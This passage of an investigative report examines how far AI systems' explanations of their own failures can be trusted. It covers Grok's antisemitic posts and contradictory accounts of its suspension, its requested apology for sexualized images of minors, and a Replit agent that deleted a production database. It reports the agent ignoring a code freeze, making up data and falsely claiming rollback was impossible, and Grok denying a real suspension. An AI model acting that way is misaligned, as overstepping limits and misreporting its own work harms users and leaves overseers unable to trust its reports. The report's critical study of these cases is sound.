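Outside sources support some details of xAI's account. NPR noticed that Grok appeared to stop giving text answers on Tuesday afternoon, which agrees with the time xAI gave for switching it off. Thezvi reported that the private version of Grok, which users reach through a separate tab, had not gone wrong. That fits a fault in the X bot's own instructions better than a fault in a model that both versions shared. The retired instructions to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media also appeared in nearly the same words in the prompt that xAI published in May, so at least part of the text was old.

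However, Willison (2025) noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people is the one missing from the published prompt history. xAI may have stopped using the line before publishing any prompts, or kept it in code outside the published files. In either case, the public could not read one of the instructions that xAI blamed most.

The update that xAI later blamed, made on the night of July 7, can't have caused the posts Grok made on July 5 and 6. On Sunday, July 6, Grok told a user that Jewish executives dominate Hollywood and that critics blame them for its progressive themes. *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* places that reply before 7:01 PM Eastern time, when xAI added new lines to the published prompt. The update xAI blamed came about 31 hours after that change. The Daily Dot found people sharing strange Grok posts from as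 early as July 5.

The Hollywood reply may have been prompted simply by a leading question. A user had asked whether "a particular group" was responsible, and such questions can draw offensive answers from a chatbot even under normal conditions. Or xAI may have started using the new lines before publishing them, since it updated the files by hand.

Those lines told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as it could substantiate them. Reporters treated them as the cause before xAI gave its account. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, linked them to the posts but also named Grok's training and the material it collects as likely factors. NPR reported that xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line on Tuesday, but xAI's technical account doesn't mention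 it. The two sets of instructions may have worked together. An ablation can show that removing a retired line stops the bad replies, but not that the retired line would have produced them without Sunday's additions.

Thezvi, writing before xAI's explanation came out, doubted that the "politically incorrect" line alone could have caused the antisemitic posts, and was very confident that adding it to the prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused them to post similar content. The post quotes another user, Wyatt Walls, who noted that xAI had made a much larger change two days earlier, removing lines that told Grok to be cautious about X posts and search results. Walls also thought Musk's posts implied fine-tuning. xAI's longer list of retired instructions resolves some of this doubt, but doesn't settle whether removing the lines about caution contributed. That matters because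 a bot that treats X posts as reliable will repeat more of what it finds there.

xAI's account is probably right about much of what happened on July 8, and it is far more specific than the company's statement in May. But it rests on xAI's own tests, whose results are unpublished. An outsider could add the same lines to a Grok model through xAI's paid API, but would not have the surrounding code or the exact input from X. The account also suits xAI, because it attributes the posts to a software accident in a week when the company had openly told its chatbot to be less politically correct.

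Grok immediately gave the same explanation. When a user complained that xAI had lobotomized it, Grok replied that "we fixed a bug that let deprecated code turn me into an unwitting echo", Engadget reported. This reply adds no evidence because it repeats xAI's explanation, down to the phrase "deprecated code".

### The suspension of August 11

X suspended Grok's account on Monday, August 11. Users said the suspension lasted less than thirty minutes. When the account returned, it posted, "Zup beaches, I'm back and more based than ever!" Users immediately asked what had happened.

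Grok told several users that X had suspended it for saying that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) reports that Grok cited the International Court of Justice, the United Nations and Amnesty International in support. NDTV (2025) reproduced a post in which Grok instead gave the reason as a breach of X's rules on hateful conduct "stemming from responses seen as antisemitic". Al-Sibai's *Grok Offers Bizarre Explanations for Why It Was Deactivated* describes replies in which Grok blamed a glitch and one in which it suspected "mass reporting" by users. Gizmodo (2025) quoted a reply in which Grok said the story of its suspension was untrue and "likely misinformation".

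Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error", AFP reported, and said Grok didn't know the reason for it. In another post he wrote that "we even do dumb stuff to ourselves". Neither X nor xAI appears to have published a cause. X didn't respond to requests for comment from AFP or The Hill (*Grok account briefly suspended on X*, 2025). NDTV also reports that Musk mentioned internal misunderstandings at the two companies, but the posts it quotes don't mention any.

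Some of these answers are compatible. For example, many users might have reported a post about Gaza, and an automated system might then have flagged it as hateful conduct.

| Grok's answer | Reported by | Could it be true together with the Gaza account? |
|---|---|---|
| X suspended it for antisemitic responses | NDTV | Only if X acted on more than one kind of post |
| Users had reported it in large numbers | Al-Sibai | Yes, if they reported the Gaza post |
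| A glitch had made it post hate speech | Al-Sibai | Only if the Gaza statements were the glitch |
| X had never suspended it | NDTV, Gizmodo | No |
| The cause was unclear | The Hill | Yes, but this answer gives no cause |

Other evidence contradicts only one of Grok's answers, its denial that it had been suspended. Users saw X's notice of the suspension, Musk discussed it, and the account announced that it was back. In one reply, Grok wrote "I'm back and was never suspended" and called the screenshot a fake left over from the July trouble. In another, it argued that it couldn't reply if its account were suspended. That shows the account was active when Grok replied, but not whether it had been suspended an hour earlier.

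The remaining explanations for the suspension are unverified. Musk called it a "dumb error", but that doesn't rule out the Gaza explanation, because an automated system could have wrongly suspended Grok over a Gaza post. Musk also had some reason to play down that explanation, since it made X look like a censor. However, Al-Sibai searched for the original Gaza post and couldn't find it. Grok said that the relevant posts had since disappeared, which is possible but would also be a convenient excuse for the missing evidence. X's moderation records should show which post or rule, if any, triggered the suspension.

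Grok told an AFP reporter that an update in July had "loosened my filters" to make it more engaging and less politically correct, and that this led it to speak bluntly about Gaza. This closely resembles the instructions xAI had blamed for the Hitler posts. But xAI said it had deleted those instructions in July, so they don't explain what Grok wrote in August well. Grok seems to have reused the published explanation of one failure for the next, as it may have done with its Holocaust remarks in May.

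### What contradictory answers can prove

When a company doesn't publish the cause of an incident, one of the few ways left to test a chatbot's explanations is to compare them with one another. If several explanations all contradict one another, at most one of them is true. Suppose that out of a hundred of Grok's answers, 60 gave one cause, 30 gave a second and 10 gave a third, and that no two of these causes could both be right. At most 60 of the answers would be correct, and all of them could be wrong, because the real cause might be one that Grok never mentioned.

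The test can't show which of Grok's accounts was true. Repetition is weak evidence for an account, because the same model wrote all the answers, probably from overlapping search results, so a popular error would recur. We also don't know which account was the most common. *Asking Grok* found that the median reply from Grok received 44 impressions and no likes, whereas reporters quoted replies that people had noticed and shared. This selection doesn't weaken the proof that some answers were false, since two genuine replies that contradict each other are enough to show that.

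Gizmodo couldn't verify the screenshots it saw of Grok's Gaza answer, although NDTV embedded a similar post from Grok's account. Thezvi adds that messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so even an authentic screenshot may not show the reason for a strange reply.

The contradictions support Musk's second statement, that Grok didn't know why it was suspended. X suspends accounts through its moderation system, and the language model would learn the reason only if someone put it into the context window. If the reason had been in its context window, Grok would probably have given it more consistently.

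### How a rumor becomes Grok's own account

Grok had plenty of other material to work from. Users usually tag it when a conversation is well under way, a median of 5.18 hours after the thread began in the *Asking Grok* data. A user who asks "Were you suspended over Gaza?" has already supplied a theory, and the earlier posts may supply others. Grok can also search X, where thousands of people may be guessing at the same thing. *ShareChat (2025)* found that 57% of 14,415 shared Grok conversations included sources. Grok cited X 40,624 times in them and Wikipedia 12,507 times. Those conversations came from the chatbot rather than the bot that replies on X, but they show how heavily Grok draws on posts there.

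The model then writes its answer in the first person. "Some users think X suspended Grok over Gaza" becomes "my account was suspended after I stated...", which makes a guess read like first-hand knowledge. People post screenshots of the answer, and Grok can find those posts when the next user asks. An answer published by The Hill seems to show this process partway through. Grok correctly wrote that no official reason existed, then added that "Grok itself claimed in now-deleted posts" that the cause was Gaza, citing its own earlier answers as if they came from someone else.

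For August this is an inference, since nobody outside X and xAI can see what Grok had read before each reply. Checking whether users proposed the Gaza theory before Grok did would help test it. But xAI had confirmed a very similar loop a month earlier. In a July 15 statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the company said that when people asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet because it had none, and used the viral "MechaHitler" meme as its answer. That meme had come from Grok's own post.

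xAI responded with a new instruction. For questions about Grok's identity, behavior or preferences, the model was to treat outside sources on the web and X as untrustworthy and avoid searching them. A Grok 4 prompt reproduced in *Don't Change My View (2025)* has a similar line about identity, and also tells the model to reject "inappropriate or vulgar prior interactions produced by Grok" when they appear in search results. It is unclear whether the bot on X had these instructions in August. If it did, they may have encouraged the denials. A model that distrusts reports about itself has only its training and its prompt to go on, and neither would normally contain news of a suspension that happened that morning.

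News reports repeated some of Grok's answers. Gizmodo wrote that X had suspended Grok for what X "vaguely described" as "inappropriate posts", but the article's only source for that phrase is Grok. Grok's full reply mentioned removing inappropriate posts, safeguards against hate speech and a focus on truth-seeking, and closely resembled the statement xAI had issued about the Hitler posts on July 8. The Daily Beast's headline gave hate speech as the reason for the suspension, while its article also quoted Grok's denial and its explanation involving Gaza.

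Grok again explained its own failure in August 2026. After falsely accusing Musk and calling for an assassination, it blamed a "prompt-injection glitch", meaning that text in its input had acted as an unauthorized instruction. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) attributes this explanation to Grok in its headline but presents the glitch as fact in its summary.

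The same month, some users of Grok.com received paragraphs of gibberish. Сизов (2026), in *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці* ("Grok keeps sending users nonsense"), reports that Grok's account on X, which the fault hadn't affected, called it a rare, temporary generation failure and pointed to a status page that showed no incidents. Grok also advised people to start a new chat. Refreshing the session often restored normal answers, though some users still got gibberish after several attempts. xAI didn't comment on the fault.

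## Grok's apology for sexualized images, January 2026

On December 24, 2025, xAI let every X user edit pictures by tagging Grok in a post. Until then only paying subscribers could do this, according to Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in a South Carolina woman's suit against the company. Users soon asked Grok to undress people in others' photos, and Grok posted the results publicly. Most of the pictures showed women, but some showed children. On New Year's Eve, Grok wrote a letter of apology for one of the pictures, and news outlets quoted it widely over the following days.

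### The request and the letter

The apology came at the end of a longer exchange. According to The London Economic, a user whose X account has since been suspended had asked Grok to undress two girls in a picture. A second user then asked Grok to estimate the girls' ages, and it put them in their early to mid teens. The same user asked about the legal consequences of creating such a picture. On December 30 Grok replied that creating one was illegal under US federal law and listed the penalties. The user requested an apology only after that reply. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) quotes the request as "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened".

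Grok addressed its answer to "Dear Community". It expressed regret that on December 28 it had "generated and shared an AI image of two young girls" in sexualized attire, and it estimated their ages at 12 to 16. It wrote that generating and sharing the image violated ethical standards "and potentially US laws on CSAM" (child sexual abuse material). It called the incident "a failure in safeguards", apologized for any harm, and ended with "xAI is reviewing to prevent future issues".

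The user's questions probably shaped the apology's contents as well as its tone. The ages and the legal problem had both come up earlier in the exchange, so Grok could have taken them from there. But it would be unlikely to learn of a review inside xAI from a thread on X.

The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk’s X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images* dates Grok's apology letter to Wednesday, December 31. The copy embedded in IBTimes UK's *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors, Admitting 'Safeguard Failures'* is dated January 1, probably because of time zones. But IBTimes UK wrote that Grok had posted "a formal apology" on December 28, and PPC Land's *Grok safety failure X's latest AI scandal* gave the same date. Both seem to have confused the date of the picture with the date of the letter. The mistake makes it look as if Grok apologized on the day of the picture,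 but it wrote the letter three days later because someone asked for it.

On January 1, when a user asked whether Grok had made sexualized images of minors, it answered that it had "reviewed recent interactions" and that there were "isolated cases". Futurism's *Buck Stopper* quotes another reply, in which Grok told a user who had been complaining for days that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". The letter does not include the claim that the cases were isolated or the promise of an urgent fix.

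### The non-apology

Other users replied to the letter with different requests. One asked for "a defiant non-apology", and Grok wrote another letter, again addressed to "Dear Community": "Some folks got upset over an AI image I generated—big deal." It suggested that people who couldn't handle innovation should log off, and signed the letter "Unapologetically, Grok". Several users had Grok rewrite the apology in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a Star Wars character. Techdirt argues that none of these was an apology from Grok, because it produces whatever kind of text a user requests.

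This is a good argument about tone. The wording of the requests produced the regret in one letter and the contempt in the other, so neither is evidence of what Grok felt, if it felt anything, or of what xAI thought. The factual claims can still have value, since a press officer could write a contrite letter or a defiant one and get the date right in both. Both of Grok's letters say that it generated the image, but the second isn't independent support, since Grok could probably read the first when writing it.

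Two publications confirm the substance of Grok's claim that it made and posted the picture. The London Economic described the exchange about it, and The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* also reported that Grok had made and posted it. The date of December 28 is less certain, though Grok was answering questions about the picture by December 30. The girls' ages are only Grok's estimate from an image.

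### Grok as company spokesman

User Mag's *Is anyone going to take accountability* lists outlets that presented the letter as an apology from Grok, including local NBC and CBS stations, Newsweek and The Guardian. Some explained that it had been written on request. The Hill's *Musk’s AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls* mentions the request in the article but not in the headline. Reuters ran a headline attributing the "safeguard lapses" to Grok, and Techdirt notes that Reuters later changed the headline and added reporting.

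Other publications treated Grok's words as the company's. The Daily Beast reported in its headline that X had admitted to the images, but the admissions in the article came from Grok. Malwarebytes' *Grok apologizes for creating image of young girls in “sexualized attire”* (2026) reported as fact that xAI was reviewing the incident, using Grok's phrase "to prevent future issues". PPC Land called the letter an "internal admission" but noted that xAI had issued no formal statement.

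xAI answered a request for comment with "Legacy Media Lies", according to Gizmodo's *People Spent the Holidays Asking Grok to Generate Sexual Images of Children*, so people turned to Grok for explanations instead. There was also some excuse for confusing the two. In July 2025 xAI had posted its own explanation of the antisemitic posts on Grok's X page, where the chatbot's generated replies also appear. In a screenshot without the user's request, the two kinds of post can look much the same.

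The Present Age objects that Grok isn't sentient and so can't apologize. Whether or not that is right, the letter shouldn't be treated as a company statement. Such a statement needs someone with the authority to make it, and there is no sign that anyone at xAI wrote or approved this one. On January 14 Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". This doesn't strictly contradict the letter, which described clothed girls, but the head of a company that had just confessed would be unlikely to say it. Nine days later, Berger Montague's lawyers, who were suing xAI and had every reason to use an admission if they thought they had one, wrote that the company's response "was not to admit that it had made a mistake".

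### "Isolated cases"

Grok's claim that the cases were isolated is the easiest to check, because the pictures were public and several groups counted them.

Grok's January 1 statement was about minors in minimal clothing, so images from the preceding days are the fairest test of it. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), by the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, analyzed more than 20,000 images that Grok generated between December 25 and January 1. A Google model classified 2% of them as showing people aged 18 or younger, in any clothing. Thirty images showed "young or very young" women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes. Some of these may have been young adults, but the sample was only a small part of Grok's output.

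*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reports that interest in Grok's images surged after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on December 31. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from then until January 8, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. The reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to detect women and the other to classify images as sexual or not, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

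The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that Musk had sued in 2023, drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualized, including 101 of likely children. From this sample, CCDH estimated that the full set contained about 3 million sexualized images, of which some 23,000 showed children. The counts appear in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

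| Who counted | Images from | Number examined | Sexualized or in minimal clothing | Minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | December 25 to January 1 | More than 20,000 | 53% | 2%, in any clothing |
| Conger and colleagues | January 1 to 7 | 525,000 | At least 41%, women only | No estimate |
| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | 20,000 | 65% | 0.5%, in sexualized images |

The sample contained only 101 images of children, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 for the total. The classification is a bigger source of doubt. CCDH counted any person in underwear or swimwear as sexualized, a definition that would include Musk's own bikini picture. It also didn't examine the original photos or the prompts, or establish whether anyone had consented, a limitation noted in Particle News' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. *Grok is a Make-or-Break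 Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 CSAM images, but that figure is a central estimate rather than a minimum, and it covers a broader category than the legal term CSAM.

Even so, the later evidence contradicts the word "isolated". If CCDH had wrongly classified nine in ten of the images of children, more than 2,000 would still remain from 11 days. Its figures also leave out pictures that users made privately. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online, had linked Grok's standalone app to sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. By early March, Irish police had 244 investigations into Grok images, about half of them concerning such material.

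Grok's statement that it had "reviewed recent interactions" is unverified. Grok can search X, so it may have looked at some posts, but a handful of search results can't show how many examples there are in total.

### Was xAI fixing it?

Grok was still producing sexualized images six days after the letter. Techdirt quotes a count by Wired of at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes on January 6. On January 8, X limited Grok's image tools on its platform to paying users. Berger Montague's complaint cites an estimate that Grok was still making 1,500 sexualized deepfakes an hour the next day.

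X first restricted what Grok could depict by announcing that users could no longer prompt Grok's account for "images of real people in revealing clothing". Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* dates the announcement to January 14. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits, and that the restriction did not cover Grok's app or website. As of January 15, 29% of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X.

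Later in January, state attorneys general wrote to the company, acknowledging that "limited measures" appeared to have reduced the volume of sexualized images but demanding assurances that the measures would last (Office of the Attorney General for D.C., *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images remained on the Grok platform.

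xAI did change the product, which partly supports what Grok wrote, but the first visible change came a week after the promise. It is unverified whether anyone was reviewing the incident on December 31, or "urgently fixing" anything when Grok wrote that. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) quotes the company as saying in November 2026 that it had "acted promptly to tighten its protections", but the quoted part of the statement gives no date for when the work began. Grok's promise is weak evidence of a review, because companies that apologize nearly always promise one, and a model asked to write an apology would probably do the same.

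### A failure of safeguards, or a lack of them

Grok's apology blamed "a failure in safeguards", an explanation now close to the center of a legal dispute. On November 23, 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued xAI, by then renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence. Virginia alleges that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). The company blames users, who it says were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards".

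Berger Montague's complaint quotes one published system prompt that gave Grok "no restrictions on adult sexual content" beyond its listed policies, and another that told it not to create child sexual abuse material, including fictional depictions. Virginia cites prompt instructions to "assume good intent" and not to take words such as "teenage" or "girl" as necessarily meaning underage. It isn't clear that these prompts governed image requests on X. If they did, Grok broke a rule against sexualized pictures of children, so "failure" is a reasonable description of what happened on December 28. The complaint argues that no instruction told Grok to refuse deepfakes of adult women, and for those images the states' description fits better than Grok's.

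The company's explanation doesn't fit the December 28 picture well. According to The Present Age, the user simply asked Grok to put the girls in "sexy underwear". Some users did circumvent the limits in other cases. Virginia itself alleges that they openly traded prompts for doing so and that the company was slow to respond.

In June 2026 Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law. That finding supports the letter's admission of wrongdoing in general terms, but doesn't explain why the safeguards didn't stop this picture. xAI doesn't seem to have published an account of the images like the one it gave of the July 2025 posts. The lawsuits may force xAI to hand over design documents and test results, which could show whether a safeguard failed or the company chose not to have one.

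## Replit's agent and the deleted database, July 2025

Replit runs a website where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of business software companies, used Replit to build a web app around a database of business contacts. After about a week of work, the agent deleted the data. Lemkin questioned the agent and posted its answers on X, and several news outlets put its statement that it had "panicked" in their headlines.

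Unlike Grok on X, the agent may still have had a record of its actions in its context window. Lemkin could also test one of the agent's claims by attempting a rollback, which returns software and its data to an earlier saved state. The Stack reported that the agent ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

### Nine days with the agent

Lemkin began posting about the project on July 11, according to Gil's *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*. By the fourth day the agent was overwriting the app on its own initiative, producing fake reports and adding people who didn't exist. Lemkin continued, and on July 17, "day 7", he posted that Replit was the most addictive app he had ever used and put his extra charges at $607.70 for three and a half days, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database,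 faked data* (2025). Gil reports that the agent admitted to being "lazy and deceptive" the same day.

Lemkin tried to stop the unwanted changes by declaring a freeze. Analytics India Magazine's *Replit AI Deletes the Company’s Entire Database and Lies About it* describes a file of directives that banned further changes "without explicit permission". The freeze was only a written instruction to the agent. Replit's software didn't enforce it, and Lemkin later concluded that it couldn't. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters against unauthorized changes. The Register quotes Lemkin giving the same figure, but right after it mentions the creation of fictional people, so it isn't clear which instruction he had repeated eleven times.

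The deletion probably happened late on Thursday, July 17, or overnight. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces a post from Friday, July 18, in which Lemkin wrote that "yesterday" had ended with the agent deleting the live production database. Most accounts date the deletion to July 18, the day he made it public. LatestLY also dates his post about the successful rollback to July 18, while The Register dates it to July 19, a difference that time zones may explain. Either way, he had the data back within about two days.

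The agent first said that the system had worked when Lemkin last logged in but the database now appeared empty, which suggested that "something happened between then and now that cleared the data", according to PC Gamer. Lemkin then asked whether it had "deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. It said yes and listed its offenses. He asked it to score the severity out of 100, and it answered 95. When he pressed it on why, it said it had "panicked instead of thinking".

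The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence, as The Stack points out, so some of the questions that shaped the agent's answers may be missing.

He went back to work on July 19. The next day he posted that nobody could enforce a freeze in an app like Replit, and seconds later the agent broke another freeze.

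### The confession, claim by claim

| The agent's claim | Kind of claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It deleted the database during a freeze | Act | Confirmed |
| It did so by running a particular command | Act | Unverified |
| The deletion removed 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies | Damage | Large loss confirmed, exact counts unverified |
| It destroyed months of work | Damage | Contradicted for the app |
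| Rollback was impossible and no database versions survived | Damage | Contradicted |
| The database already looked empty | Cause | Unverified |
| It panicked | Motive | Untestable |
| The severity was 95 out of 100 | Damage | Untestable |

On July 20, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the agent's main claim about what it had done, writing on X that it had "deleted data from the production database". His admission deserves a good deal of weight because it was embarrassing for a company that advertised "the safest place for vibe coding". The evidence that a freeze was in force comes from Lemkin, but Masad didn't dispute it and wrote that Replit had heard the "'code freeze' pain loud and clear".

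Gil and The Cyber Express both used headlines in which the agent wiped the company's "codebase", which would mean the program's source code. But the agent correctly wrote, as quoted by LatestLY, "I deleted the entire database without permission", and then mentioned the "code and action freeze". That wording repeats Lemkin's question almost exactly, so it shows little about what the agent could recall. The record counts and the name of the command are more informative because his question didn't include them.

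The agent could have taken the counts from an earlier query in its context window. SaaStr later gave the same figures, by which time it could have counted the records in the restored database. But it kept the plus sign in "1,196+", which suggests that someone copied the numbers from the agent's message. Some of the records may have been fake, since Gil reports that the agent had begun overwriting the real database with fake entries days earlier.

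The agent's phrase "months of work" is wrong about the app, because Lemkin had been using Replit for less than two weeks. SaaStr puts the effort at more than 100 hours. Someone may have spent months collecting the contacts, but the agent had no obvious way to know that. News coverage still repeated the claim as fact. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* says that Lemkin "spent months working on a database".

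80 Level quotes the agent as saying it ran `npm run db:push` "without your permission because I panicked". Analytics India Magazine adds that the agent had seen an empty database and assumed the push would be safe. But if the database was already empty, this command can't have emptied it, so the agent's explanation doesn't account for the lost data.

Commands with this name usually change a database's structure to match the program's code, and they can delete tables that the code no longer mentions. Perhaps a faulty query returned nothing although the data was intact, and the push then deleted everything. Perhaps an earlier command had already deleted the data, and the push did little further harm. Or the agent may have put the events in the wrong order in its account. Replit's logs should show which happened, but the company doesn't seem to have released them. Masad's post confirms that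 the agent deleted data but doesn't name the command.

The agent's claim that it panicked can't be tested, as is usual with claims about motive, but the command has a more ordinary explanation. When a query unexpectedly returns nothing during development, programmers often recreate the tables, and a model trained on their work is likely to do the same. SaaStr puts "panicked" in quotation marks but otherwise accepts the agent's explanation for the deletion.

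Nobody had defined what the numbers on the scale meant when the agent scored itself 95. Asking an agent to rate its own wrongdoing just after it has confessed also makes a high number more likely. The agent presumably gave the score before Lemkin got his data back, and most people would rate a recoverable loss lower.

### Why the rollback worked

Lemkin reported that the agent had told him it had destroyed all versions of the database and that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases. Both claims were false. They were also hard to reconcile, since a service that kept no old versions would have had none to destroy.

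Replit had launched a feature called App History in May 2025. Soto (2025) explains how it works in *Replit App History*, a post on the blog of Neon, the company that supplied Replit's databases. Whenever the agent finishes a piece of work, Replit saves a checkpoint of the code and the state of the database at that moment. Neon keeps a history of changes, typically for up to seven days, instead of copying the whole database each time. It can open a "branch" showing the data as it stood at any point in that period. To roll back, Replit picks the branch that matches the checkpoint and makes it the current database.

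A command such as `db:push` changes a database's current state but wouldn't normally alter the history that Neon keeps, so the agent could empty every table and still leave the earlier versions intact. Customers could also read in Replit's quick-start guide, quoted by The Stack, that a rollback undoes code edits "as well as any database changes".

The first part of the agent's claim had still been true a few months earlier. Replit already let users return to earlier versions of their code, and App History let them restore the data as well. Anthropic released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on May 22, the day after Soto's post, so their training data is very unlikely to have covered the new feature. Without current documentation, the model was most likely to describe the old product, or software tools in general. Git, the usual tool for saving versions of code, doesn't restore a database.

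Masad wrote that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", and SaaStr's account matches this. The missing docs explain why the agent said rollback wasn't supported, but not why it said it had destroyed every version. That was a claim about a particular event, and the agent apparently made it up. The PocketOS case of April 2026 involved a similar mistake about backups.

If Lemkin had believed the agent's claim that the deletion couldn't be reversed, and had given up and waited more than a week, Neon might have discarded the history he needed, making the claim true. Analytics India Magazine reported the claim as fact, writing that "there was no way to reverse the operation" in an article that also mentions Replit's one-click restore.

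Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Fortune credits Lemkin, while SFist (2025) reports that Replit confirmed the data was restored from backup and attributed the agent's false claim to "hallucination". Both may be describing the same rollback, which a customer starts and Replit's systems carry out.

### Lying or ignorance

Lemkin first said the agent "hid and lied about it". A week later he blamed the underlying model. The podcast 20VC (2025), on which he is a regular guest, listed a segment on July 24 called "Why Claude Lies To You and Cannot Be Trusted". In SaaStr's write-up of that episode, he calls Claude "a heat-seeking missile to make you happy". He says it will try the first time it is asked for something, but by the third request it "goes off the rails and makes stuff up". He also says it speaks truthfully about facts it has made up, which is closer to confabulation than to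 lying.

A tendency to please users could explain why the agent agreed so readily with Lemkin's accusation. It doesn't explain the rollback claim well, because telling him his data was gone forever was the least welcome answer the agent could have given. The claim wouldn't have hidden anything either, since it made the damage look worse and would have made Lemkin angrier with the agent if he had believed it.

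The agent could only have lied about the rollback if it had information that the rollback worked. The best evidence of what information it had would be the full contents of its context window, including the system prompt, the descriptions of its tools and any messages about saved checkpoints. If these showed that checkpoints included the database, ignorance would be a much less likely explanation. The agent's written reasoning, if Replit kept any, could be even stronger evidence. If the agent wrote there that a restore was possible and then told Lemkin that it wasn't, that would be strong evidence of deception.

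Replit could also have replayed the saved session many times, adding the relevant page of documentation in half of the runs. If the false claim disappeared when the page was present, ignorance would be the natural explanation. If the agent kept making the claim even when given the correct answer, Lemkin's reading would look much stronger.

Before Replit changed the product, any customer could have run an easier test by asking a fresh agent, which had deleted nothing, whether a rollback restores the database. If it also said no, the original agent's answer could be explained without assuming that it was covering up the deletion. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

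Given the available evidence, ignorance is a much better explanation. Fortune reports that Lemkin came to think the agent had either made up its answer or not known the options. The agent could still have said it didn't know, or told him to check with Replit before he gave up. Lemkin told Fortune he should have challenged it.

The agent's first answer, that "something happened" to clear the data, is a better candidate for concealment. If the command was in its context window at the time, the agent left out the most important thing it could have told Lemkin. He noticed the wording, and complained on the podcast that agents hide what they did and "use passive voice like it did with me". But he had just logged back in, and the agent may have been working in a new session, or in one that had been compacted and no longer contained the command. It named the command, `db:push`, soon afterward, so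 it had probably found a record of it, though the command would also have been easy to guess.

### The 4,000 invented people

Many retellings add that the agent invented 4,000 people to hide the deletion. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* lists a Cybernews headline in which the agent wipes the database, fabricates 4,000 users "and lies to cover its tracks". SFist says the agent tried to cover up the incident by fabricating reports and user data.

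The order of events doesn't support this. According to Gil, the agent was inventing people by the fourth day, well before the deletion. Tom's Hardware lists made-up data among the problems Lemkin already knew about on day 8. The Register quotes his complaint that the agent "kept covering up bugs and issues by creating fake data" before turning to the deletion. So Lemkin did accuse the agent of using fake data to cover things up, but he was talking about bugs, not the deletion.

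The figure of 4,000 comes from a video Lemkin posted on LinkedIn, which The Register describes as detailing "other errors". The Register doesn't say when those records were created, so they could have come later than the rest of the fake data. But they can't have disguised the loss, because the agent first told Lemkin that the database appeared empty.

### Masad's account and the missing postmortem

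In the answers that news outlets quoted, the agent blamed its own judgment. It didn't mention that development and production shared a single database, which was the cause Replit moved fastest to fix. Programmers normally try out changes on a separate copy, where a mistake does little harm. On Replit, a command that is routine during development acted on Lemkin's live records. SaaStr calls this the biggest issue and accepts some of the blame, saying "we never thought" the two would be the same database. Lemkin said on the podcast that vibe-coding apps use one database for both for the sake of speed, "which is magic when you start".

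Masad wrote on July 20 that Replit had spent the weekend starting to separate development and production databases automatically. It was also working on staging environments, which are separate copies of a system for testing, and on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Replit would also force the agent to search Replit's documentation. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze, because a user who leaves that mode must again rely on the agent to obey.

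Some coverage listed the one-click restore among the new safeguards, but Masad had presented it as an existing feature ("Thankfully, we have backups"), and Soto had described it two months earlier. The mistake makes the agent's claim look more accurate than it was, because it suggests that no such restore existed when Lemkin asked.

Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened" (quoted by NDTV). Replit doesn't appear to have published one. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database's entry listed five press reports and no postmortem.

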